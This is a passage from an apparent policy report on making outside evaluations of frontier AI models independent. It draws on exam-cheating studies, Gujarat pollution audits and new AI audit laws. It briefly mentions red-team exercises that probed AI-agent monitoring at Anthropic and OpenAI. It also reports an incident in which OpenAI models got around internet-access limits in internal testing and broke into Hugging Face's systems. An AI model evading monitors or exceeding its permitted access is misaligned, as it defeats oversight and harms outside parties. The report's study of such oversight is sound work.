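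The most even comparison between two developers concerns a safeguard. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had missed, which may show only that it helps to have someone new look.

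Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study that METR ran in February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR made its own assessment rather than re-scoring a verdict that Google or Meta had already published. METR also names Amazon, but not xAI, among the companies that have worked with it on pilot risk assessments.

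All five of METR's reviews of a developer's written risk argument are about Anthropic, so they can't show whether Anthropic is more or less lenient than its competitors.

### Only companies that let reviewers in can be caught

The public knows about the missing survey answer and the private doubts over the factor of 2 because Anthropic let METR see the survey data and the private report, which it could have withheld.

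A developer can appear more careful than a competitor because outsiders review fewer of its reports. Suppose Developer A makes a serious error in 20 of its 100 safety reports and lets outsiders review all of them. Developer B makes a serious error in 60 of its 100 but lets outsiders review only ten, chosen at random. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the reports they see, the public will hear of 16 errors at A and about five at B. B will appear more careful, although it makes three times as many serious errors.

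Counting errors per review would correct this, giving 16% for A and 48% for B. But this works only if B chooses its ten reports at random, and a developer that picks which work to open to review has an incentive to pick its best. A developer may also be able to block a bad review. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review. It didn't ask for any redactions, but if it had blocked the review, outsiders might not have known there was one.

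Even at Anthropic, these findings didn't come through the official route to an outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August report.

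## Does it help to bring in outside proctors and scorers?

METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's reasoning after Anthropic had run and scored the tests. Outsiders can also come in earlier, to watch the test or handle the answers. Several countries have tried this in schools, and the cleanest evidence comes from Italy, which sent outsiders to randomly chosen schools.

### Italy's random examiners

Italian pupils sit national tests in maths and Italian in second and fifth grade, at about ages 7 and 10. INVALSI, the government agency that runs the tests, uses them to show schools and ministers how pupils are doing. The results don't affect anyone's pay or school place, but many people expected the government to judge teachers by them one day, and schools can show good results to parents.

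A teacher from the same school normally runs the test, but not one who teaches that class or the subject being tested. Teachers then copy each pupil's answers onto a machine-readable form and send it to INVALSI. In 2010 INVALSI sent outside examiners, mostly retired teachers or teachers from other kinds of school, to 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 classes in each grade. It picked 1,385 of 7,700 schools at random, giving larger schools a higher chance of selection, and then picked one or two classes per grade in each. The examiner watched the test and copied the answers onto the forms.

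Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, split the examiners' effect in two. The direct effect is the gap between watched classes and other classes in the same school. The spillover is the gap between those other classes and classes in schools that had no examiner at all. These are the maths results, in percentage points of correct answers:

| Classes | Score in schools with no examiner | Direct effect | Spillover | Total |
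|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second grade, all Italy | 62.9 | −4.2 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Fifth grade, all Italy | 65.1 | −2.8 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Fifth grade, North | 63.9 | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Fifth grade, Centre | 64.0 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Fifth grade, South | 66.8 | −4.9 | −1.0 | −6.0 |

These averages include honest classes, so scores must have dropped much further in the classes where someone had been cheating. The drops also varied enough between regions to change their order. In schools without an examiner, the South led the North by about three points in fifth-grade maths. If we subtract the total effect from each region's score, the North leads by more than one point.

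### Nerves or cheating?

Bertoni and colleagues found no sign that outside examiners lowered fifth-graders' scores by making them nervous. INVALSI had asked the pupils how they felt. In schools without an examiner, 19% said they had been too nervous to find the answers. In classes with an examiner, the figure was 0.9 percentage points lower, and slightly more pupils said they had been calm.

The scores are better evidence than a children's questionnaire. They varied about 6% more within watched classes and fell further among weaker pupils (by 4.3 points at the bottom quartile, against 2.9 at the top). Cheating helps weak pupils most and makes classmates' answers more alike, so stopping it should produce both changes. There is no obvious reason why nerves would. Pupils' rank on the test also matched their earlier school grades more closely when an examiner was there.

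The spillover is odder, because teachers knew that the examiner would stay with one class. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that some teachers feared a visit anyway, or didn't want the watched class to look much worse than the rest.

The spillover may also be partly an illusion. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2016) found that examiners were placed in large classes more often than a random draw within schools would produce. *Monitoring and Sanctioning Cheating at School* (Lucifora and Tonello, 2019) suggests that a head teacher might steer the examiner towards a better class. The remaining classes would then be weaker than average, and their lower scores would look like a spillover. Comparing whole schools avoids this problem because INVALSI chose the schools at random, and studies that do so still find clear drops.

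### Teachers who didn't copy the answers

Pupils may have copied from each other, teachers may have given hints or extra time, or someone may have changed the answers afterwards. Bertoni and colleagues couldn't tell these apart, because they all produce higher and more similar scores. Angrist and colleagues argue that teachers filling in the forms were mainly responsible.

The study used three years of tests and a statistical method for flagging suspicious classes, similar to the one Jacob and Levitt used in Chicago. In maths, it flagged about 6% of classes nationally and 13–14% in the South. An examiner somewhere in the school reduced the rate by about 3 percentage points nationally and about 6 in the South.

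Pupils had little reason to cheat, since INVALSI never gives them their own scores. Manipulation was also less common in larger classes, even though copying from a neighbour should be easier there. This is probably because several teachers shared the paperwork for a large class, while a teacher with a small class did it alone.

The most telling evidence is that scores in the manipulated classes were close to perfect on every question, easy or hard. A teacher who wanted to make a class look good without attracting attention would have corrected mainly the hard ones. Angrist and colleagues conclude that these teachers didn't transcribe the pupils' answers and just copied out a full set of right ones. They compare this to "curbstoning", in which survey interviewers invent responses instead of knocking on doors.

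New York's teachers probably wanted to spare their pupils, and Chicago's were under pressure to raise results. The Italian teachers seem to have wanted to avoid tedious work without overtime pay. Bertoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Scores fell by about five points in schools with an above-average share of tenured teachers, whose jobs were very secure, and by two points elsewhere.

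Even this casual manipulation could have badly misled the government. In the South, ten fewer pupils in a class appeared to raise maths scores by about 0.1 standard deviations. The benefit disappeared once Angrist and colleagues accounted for manipulation. Smaller classes scored higher because their teachers made up more of the answers.

The examiners both watched the test and filled in the forms, so the experiment can't show how much each job contributed. If Angrist and colleagues are right that teachers were faking the forms, filling them in mattered more, because an examiner who only watched the test would have left the forms to the teachers.

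### Absent pupils and shamed schools

Lucifora and Tonello studied older pupils, in sixth and tenth grade, using INVALSI's estimate of the probability of cheating in each class. Having an examiner in the school lowered that estimate by about 20%, but the share of pupils absent on test day rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 8%.

Schools learned only a few days ahead that an examiner was coming, but that gave them time to suggest that weak pupils stay home. Pupils could also have decided this for themselves, and the data don't show which happened. In classes of 25, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in absences means one extra absentee in every three or four classes, which can't have offset much of the examiner's effect. Bertoni and colleagues found slightly fewer absences among fifth-graders when an examiner came, so this may be a problem only with pupils old enough to skip school.

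INVALSI also tried penalties, which it introduced without warning in September 2012. If a class's cheating index was above a set level, INVALSI reduced its scores in proportion:

corrected score = score × (1 − index)

A class with a score of 80 and an index of 0.3 would get 56. If the index was above 0.5, INVALSI withheld the results. About half of all schools had at least one class penalised.

Lucifora and Tonello couldn't simply compare penalised schools with the rest, because the penalised schools had already cheated more. Instead, they again used the random assignment of examiners. Schools that had an examiner in spring 2012 cheated less that year, so they were about 3 percentage points less likely to get a penalty in the autumn. If penalties deterred cheating, these schools should have cheated slightly more than others the following spring. Lucifora and Tonello found no significant effect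 of penalties on cheating, though penalties seemed to reduce absences.

This is weak evidence that penalties can't work. The method relies on a difference of only 3 points and assumes that an examiner's visit has no effect of its own a year later. The result for absences also changed between drafts. An earlier version, *Monitoring and sanctioning cheating at school* (2016), reported that penalties could make strategic absence worse. The penalties were also mild, since they cost schools no money and came months after the test.

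### How long one visit lasts

INVALSI draws a new sample of schools every year, which makes it possible to see what happens after the examiner has gone. Bertoni, Brunello and colleagues (2021), in *Does monitoring deter future cheating?*, followed fifth-grade results in 6,790 groups of schools between 2014 and 2017:

| When the examiner came | Maths score | Cheating index in maths |
|---|---|---|
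| This year | −5.4% | −43% |
| Last year | −0.7% | −12% |
| Two years ago | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A year later, the effect on scores is only marginally significant, but the fall in the cheating index is more convincing. In the longer working paper, *External Monitors and Score Manipulation in Italian Schools* (2019), the effect is concentrated in schools with 35 or fewer pupils in the grade. A year after a visit, their maths scores were still 4.4% lower and their cheating index 62% lower. Many of these schools have a single fifth-grade class, so a sudden recovery in scores would be easy to notice. By the second year, even these schools showed no clear effect.

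The delayed effect appeared in the North and Centre but not in the South, where manipulation was worst. Bertoni and colleagues therefore suggest visiting northern and central schools every other year and sending the examiners this frees up to the South.

INVALSI sends outside examiners to about a fifth of schools each year. If each draw is independent, 36% of schools (1 − 0.8²) have had a visit this year or last. The other 64% have had time to return to their old habits. An examiner costs 200 euros a day, so putting one in every second- and fifth-grade class would cost about 12 million euros per day of testing. Bertoni and colleagues thought it would also be hard to find enough qualified people.

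Examiners made much less difference when the test mattered more. Bertoni and colleagues (2013) had expected the opposite, reasoning that people cheat more when they have more to gain. But in eighth grade, where the test counts towards pupils' final exam mark, an examiner lowered maths scores by only 0.9% and literacy scores by 0.4%. Schools may already have supervised this test strictly, leaving little cheating to stop, or pupils with so much at stake may have kept cheating in front of the examiner. The data don't show which explanation is right, and this matters to anyone hoping to use outside proctors in a high-stakes test.

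### Cameras and prison in Romania

Romania's Baccalaureate largely decides who goes to university. Until 2009, between 80% and 90% of pupils passed, partly because of bribery. Classmates pooled money to pay proctors to ignore cheating or help with it. Wealthier families could also pay a scorer privately for a better mark, or have a pupil's paper swapped for a correct one. In 2010, anti-corruption investigators revealed that teachers had handed out batches of identical answers, and many teachers went on trial.

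The government responded in 2011 by threatening teachers who took bribes with loss of pay, dismissal or prison. Pupils caught cheating couldn't retake the exam for at least a year. The education ministry also urged counties to install cameras in exam centres. Of the 42 counties, 25 did so that year, and the rest followed in 2012, when cameras became compulsory.

*Fighting Corruption in Education*, by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, uses the records of about 730,000 pupils to compare how scores changed in counties with and without cameras. The national pass rate fell from 81% in 2009 to 48% in 2011, partly because the exam's format changed in 2010. Cameras lowered a pupil's chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points, beyond any effect of the threats, and lowered overall scores by 0.31 standard deviations.

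Counties decided for themselves whether to install cameras in 2011, and those that didn't were poorer on average. Borcan and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each county with its own earlier trend. The difference is also less of a concern because scores in the counties that waited fell again in 2012, when their cameras arrived.

The effect of the threats is harder to measure because they applied everywhere at once. On the written Romanian exam, whose format hadn't changed, cameras accounted for about 40% of the fall in scores. Pupils also took an oral Romanian exam that didn't affect whether they passed, and scores on that didn't fall. So pupils probably hadn't become worse at Romanian, and the threats are a plausible explanation for much of the remaining fall in written scores.

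In neighbouring Moldova, the pass rate fell from above 90% to 88% in 2012, when the government threatened punishment, and then to 68% in 2013, when it added cameras. Moldova's threats were less believable than Romania's, because Romania had just put many teachers on trial. But in both countries the threats worked best when someone could see what was happening in the exam room.

### Poor pupils lost most

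Borcan and colleagues found that exam cameras reduced poor pupils' chance of passing by 14.3 percentage points and other pupils' by 8.1. The gap remained when they compared pupils with similar middle school grades. Poor pupils also became less likely to enter an elite university. The researchers had expected honest exams to help poor pupils, because bribes cost money.

The pooled bribes probably explain this. Once the proctors agreed to look away, everyone in the room could cheat, including pupils who hadn't contributed. Cameras stopped that, but they couldn't record private payments to markers, which only better-off families could afford. Borcan and colleagues think the loss of the shared bribes mattered more than any switch to private ones, and that the cheating had hidden a gap in what pupils knew.

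Strict proctoring with lax scoring can therefore make a test less fair in one respect, because it stops the kind of cheating anyone can do but not the expensive kind.

### A different paper for every pupil

Indonesia dealt with cheating by changing the exam itself. Teachers and pupils in many schools had been sharing answer sheets during the national exams. In 2015 the government began moving the exams at the end of junior and senior secondary school onto computers. SMERU (2020), an Indonesian research institute, explains that the system takes questions directly from a server and gives each pupil a different version, so a shared answer sheet is useless.

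*From Cheating to Learning?*, a working paper by Suryadarma, Pradhan and colleagues, covers the gradual switch in junior secondary schools from 2015 to 2019. Schools' average scores fell by 0.4 standard deviations after the switch to computers. Some pupils may have done worse because they weren't used to computers, but scores fell further in schools whose earlier answers had looked suspicious, which points to cheating. Cheating also declined in schools still using paper as more of their neighbours switched. Suryadarma and colleagues think cheating had become less socially acceptable.

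Sending in more proctors might have achieved less than using computers. The published version of the study, *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, points out that pupils, teachers and officials all benefit from high grades. A computer has no stake in the grades, but a proctor from the same system may not want to stop cheating that benefits everyone in it.

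Scores in Indonesia recovered within two years. Pupils may have started studying once they could no longer cheat, which is the hopeful explanation, or schools may mainly have got used to the new test. The second happened in the American district that changed its maths test in 1987, where scores also dropped and then recovered. We can't tell from the recovery alone which explanation is right for Indonesia.

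### Which of the seven steps each remedy protects

Watching a test, scoring it and taking the answers out of people's hands are different jobs, and each protects a different part of an evaluation:

| Remedy | Example | Step it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the test | Romania's cameras | Running | Favours from the scorer |
| Watching and recording the answers | Italy's examiners | Running, and the handover to scoring | Who turns up for the test |
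| Scoring by outsiders | New York's central scoring | Scoring | Help during the test |
| Delivering the test by computer | Indonesia's exams | Running | Practice aimed at the test |
| Correcting or withholding suspicious results | Italy's penalties | Publishing | Cheating that the index misses |

A proctor on a dangerous-capability test for a frontier model would need to notice when the model didn't get help it should have had, which is harder to spot than the improper help a school proctor looks for. Proctoring therefore protects elicitation only if the proctor knows how to get good work out of a model.

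A developer can do the equivalent of strategic absence by choosing which version of a model is tested. If the developer supplies a version that still refuses dangerous questions, a proctor could watch every minute of a capability test and learn very little. The evaluator would have to check which version it had been given before the test began.

None of these remedies gives outsiders a say in choosing the test, setting the threshold or interpreting the result. They didn't need to in Italy, Romania or Indonesia, because schools had no control over those steps. A developer that controls all three could let outsiders monitor and score the test and still have considerable influence over the verdict.

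## Does it matter who chooses and pays the outside evaluator?

In New York and Italy, public officials decided who would replace the school's own staff. AI developers usually pick their outside evaluators and often pay them, so an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to please the company. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

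The state of Gujarat requires its dirtier industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year. Its High Court created the system in 1996 because government inspections didn't seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and wastewater pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

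The court set rules to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

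Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
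2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

For each pollutant, the accuracy measure was

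d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the back-check readings. The researchers averaged d across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant perfect agreement, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

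Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the usual system, whose auditors didn't know this could happen. At those plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. The back-checks put it at 59%. The auditors' reports also bunched just inside the limit, much as New York's exam scores did at 65. This is the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

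| Plants | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the usual system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

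Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the board rarely penalized smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty. An honest evaluation of an AI model may have just as little effect if nobody acts on it.

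### Choice, money or checking?

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. These firms told the truth more often when the plant couldn't choose them or set their fee and a false reading might be caught, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms signing up.

We can't tell which of these changes had the most effect. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, and because they doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop around for a lenient auditor. If auditors get more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and invent the readings.

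The accuracy bonus came a year later, so its effect is a little easier to isolate. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules and stayed flat at other plants. There is also tentative evidence that surprise checks help by themselves, because auditors under the usual system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised. The Gujarat results are strong evidence for the whole package, but they don't prove that a central fund would be enough.

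The state adopted random assignment in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and neither the plant nor the regulator has a say. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. The experiment didn't test having plants pay, since its auditors were paid from a fund raised for the study. The arrangement still makes sense, because payment by the plant is a problem mainly when the plant can switch to another auditor.

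A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get the verdict it wants even if the evaluator is sincere. Suppose two of six qualified evaluators would honestly judge a borderline model safe to release. With random assignment, the developer would get a favourable verdict one time in three. If it could choose the evaluator and knew all six reputations, it could get one every time, and a rule against paying for results wouldn't prevent this.

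Credit ratings went wrong in a similar way. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

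In related work on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the usual system. A developer that wants customers and regulators to believe its results might likewise pay extra for a strict evaluator. In Gujarat, though, this incentive wasn't nearly enough to make the average report accurate.

### Exam boards in England

Schools in England choose among several exam boards, which set and mark the papers and charge a fee for each entry. A board gains nothing from any one pupil's grade, but a school can switch if it thinks another board's exam is easier.

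In *The administration of examinations for 15–19 year olds in England* (2012), the House of Commons Education Committee concluded that competition between exam boards was making syllabuses less demanding. It was less worried about grading, where the regulator, Ofqual, could compare the boards. The committee recommended national syllabuses and a stronger regulator, but decided against a single board, partly because of the cost and disruption. It based its judgement on what witnesses told MPs, so the report is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

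Ofqual uses pupils' earlier results to keep grades comparable across exam boards. If two boards' candidates did equally well at primary school, roughly the same share should get each grade at 16, and a board whose grades are too far from this prediction has to justify them. That makes it hard for a board to win customers with generous grades. An easy syllabus is harder to detect, because the grades can look normal while the pupils have learned less.

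There are too few frontier models for the statistical method to work in AI, but the problem with syllabuses probably carries over. An evaluator competing for a developer's business could offer a narrower evaluation, with fewer tests the model might do badly on, and still report the results truthfully.

### Who pays AI's evaluators now

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and the tokens to run them. It still depends on developers, because they can decide not to invite it back.

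In other cases, the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues give Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consulting firm Accenture as an example. Any one evaluation may be a small job for a large consultancy, which should make it easier to deliver bad news. But a consultancy that also hopes to sell the developer other services has more to lose.

An auditor's financial ties to its client were a problem at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also point to conflicts of interest that don't appear in a contract. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may hold shares in it that they can't yet sell, and others may hope for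 a job there.

Evaluators have started writing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Kalkar and colleagues recommend guidance by Stosz and colleagues (2025), which requires people to recuse themselves if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company being evaluated. They would also ban evaluators from selling a developer advice on how to fix the problems they find.

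These rules are worth having and easy to adopt. But an evaluator with no shares in the developer and no consulting contract may still need the developer to hire it again next year.

### What the laws say about choosing

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

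The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, each developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and its report must disclose any conflicts of interest. The penalty for first skipping an audit is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

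The developer still chooses the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The act doesn't license auditors, limit how many years they can work for the same developer, or provide for anyone to repeat their work. Gujarat already certified its auditors and limited them to three years in a row at a plant when those auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. AI auditors may behave better, because they have reputations to protect and developers must publish the audit reports, with redactions. But the ban on fees that depend on the result covers only the current year's fee, and the prospect of next year's fee may still influence the auditor.

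The act also requires an audit only of compliance with its terms, including whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. If that framework sets its thresholds too high, an honest auditor can still give the developer a clean report.

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would deal with that gap. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same cutoff as in Illinois. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says an auditor would certify that a developer follows its published framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also assess whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations, and Kalkar and colleagues say they would carry out the assessments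 every six months.

Developers would still typically choose and pay these organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. States might not be able to fix this later, because the bill would stop them from passing new laws on outside audits of frontier developers, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes.

California's SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), doesn't require anyone to have an evaluation. A state agency will designate verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. An earlier version of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards, which would have given them a strong reason to look for an organisation with easy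 standards.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to appoint independent outside evaluators in some cases. They don't have to appoint an evaluator if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable.

The newest commitment is the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

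| Rule | Is an outsider compulsory? | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Not laid down |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants one | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months for the largest | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer |
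| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Developer | Developer |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Yes, every year | Software, at random | Plant, at a fixed price |

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie make the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators and move them to another company after a set period. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

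They would have the Frontier Model Forum set it up, which is practical because its members have the money. But those members are the developers, and a company that disliked its evaluations could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people can post. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board depends on Meta for more when that money runs out.

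Their own version would be compulsory. The law would make companies pay, as it already does for the body that oversees American companies' auditors, and a publicly accountable body would approve the fees. Evaluators would bid for each job with a written plan, and a committee on which companies had no vote would choose among the qualified bidders. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but couldn't name a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests that neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto.

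One objection is that a new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work and may miss things that a familiar one would catch. Duflo and colleagues accept this for complicated work such as financial audits and suggest assignments of more than a year. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as someone other than the developer decides when the assignment ends.

The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who find "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often know each other and think alike about AI's risks. In the six-evaluator example, random assignment helped because the evaluators disagreed. If all six would pass the model, it doesn't matter who chooses among them. A fund could pay to train people from other backgrounds, but they wouldn't be ready in time to evaluate the next few models.

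### Licences

Supporters of licensing would rather have private verifiers compete. AI Frontiers traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses organisations to check for them. Officials know less about frontier models than developers do, and any detailed rules they write will soon be out of date. Verifiers who work with the technology every day and can lose business to a better competitor should keep their methods current.

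Competition gives customers more of what they want, and here the customer is the developer. It may want a verifier that is quick, technically skilled and cheap, which would be good for everyone, but it may also want a lenient one. A licence sets a minimum standard, but every auditor in Gujarat's usual system was licensed.

Besides checking qualifications at the start, a licensing body could inspect a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, and withdraw an organisation's status for serious or repeated failures, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. These inspections would make licensing more like the back-checks in Gujarat. Allowing evaluators to be sued for careless work would also help, but the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act protected them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

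Licensing and a common fund can work together. Licensing can determine which evaluators are qualified, and the fund can then assign one of them to the job. Kalkar and colleagues propose both.

### Insurance

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the hired verifier with an insurer. If developers had to carry liability insurance, the insurer would need to judge how dangerous each model was, and would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger. By contrast, a lenient auditor in Gujarat gained a customer and lost no money over the pollution.

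Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent in industrial safety. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV, whose inspectors now check everything from cars to medical devices.

Boilers are easier to insure than frontier models, because there are many boilers and one exploding doesn't cause others to explode. An insurer could be far too lenient about a rare disaster for years without finding out. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a claim is 1% a year. A fair premium, before costs, is $10 million. A careless insurer that puts the chance at 0.2% can charge $2 million and win the business. It then has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim, and meanwhile it will look like the better judge of risk.

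The insurer also loses no more than the policy limit, even if the harm is greater. Koivula and Tlaie say that AI's risks are hard to insure because they are global, and that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. Insurance therefore looks more promising for smaller, more frequent harms, where insurers would soon learn from their mistakes, than for the catastrophes that most frontier safety evaluations are about.

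### A government examiner

A government could also do the testing itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does for some models. It could charge developers for this instead of using taxpayers' money. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but they can't take a drug to a more lenient agency if they dislike the decision.

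The usual objection is that governments can't keep up with the technology or match the industry's salaries. Kalkar and colleagues add that government budgets and priorities shift with politics, so they think the body overseeing evaluators might do better outside government. Gujarat's experience is also a warning, since its court turned to private auditors only after government inspections had disappointed it.

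Britain's financial regulator can order an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, and can either appoint the expert itself or let the firm do so. A government that couldn't hire enough people to test frontier models could likewise appoint outside evaluators and have developers pay them. In Gujarat's experiment, too, private firms did the audits and colleges did the back-checks, but the plants no longer chose their auditors.

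## What do today's outside evaluators control, and what do developers keep?

Most outside evaluations of frontier models still depend on agreements the developer could have refused, and the terms vary widely. In 2026, METR's work alone included testing models remotely, reviewing risk reports, assessing four companies at once, investigating an incident inside OpenAI, and moving six people into Anthropic's offices.

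### Testing from outside

Outside evaluators most often test a near-final model by sending it tasks through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 this way and published a summary in June. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, then ran and scored them itself.

The tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of what Mythos 5 could do. Drawing also on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information from the developer. METR controlled the whole test but still needed information from Anthropic to interpret the result.

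Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks such tests also come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's controls, which an outsider can't examine through an API. Apollo's example is an incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This problem arose much earlier in development than outside testing normally begins.

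Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. It is part of the government, so it doesn't risk losing a contract with the developer. It chooses its own tests and publishes some of the results, including its findings on Mythos 5.2 in December. But it has relied on voluntary access since its founding in 2023, so the developer can decide whether the institute gets a model, how early, and which version.

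Other governments' institutes may control much less. Adan and colleagues looked at who did what in three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute ran no tests, and the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Being a public body protects an institute from commercial pressure but doesn't guarantee control of the test.

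### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose only the non-public facts that the company approved. METR then wrote the public report and published it in May.

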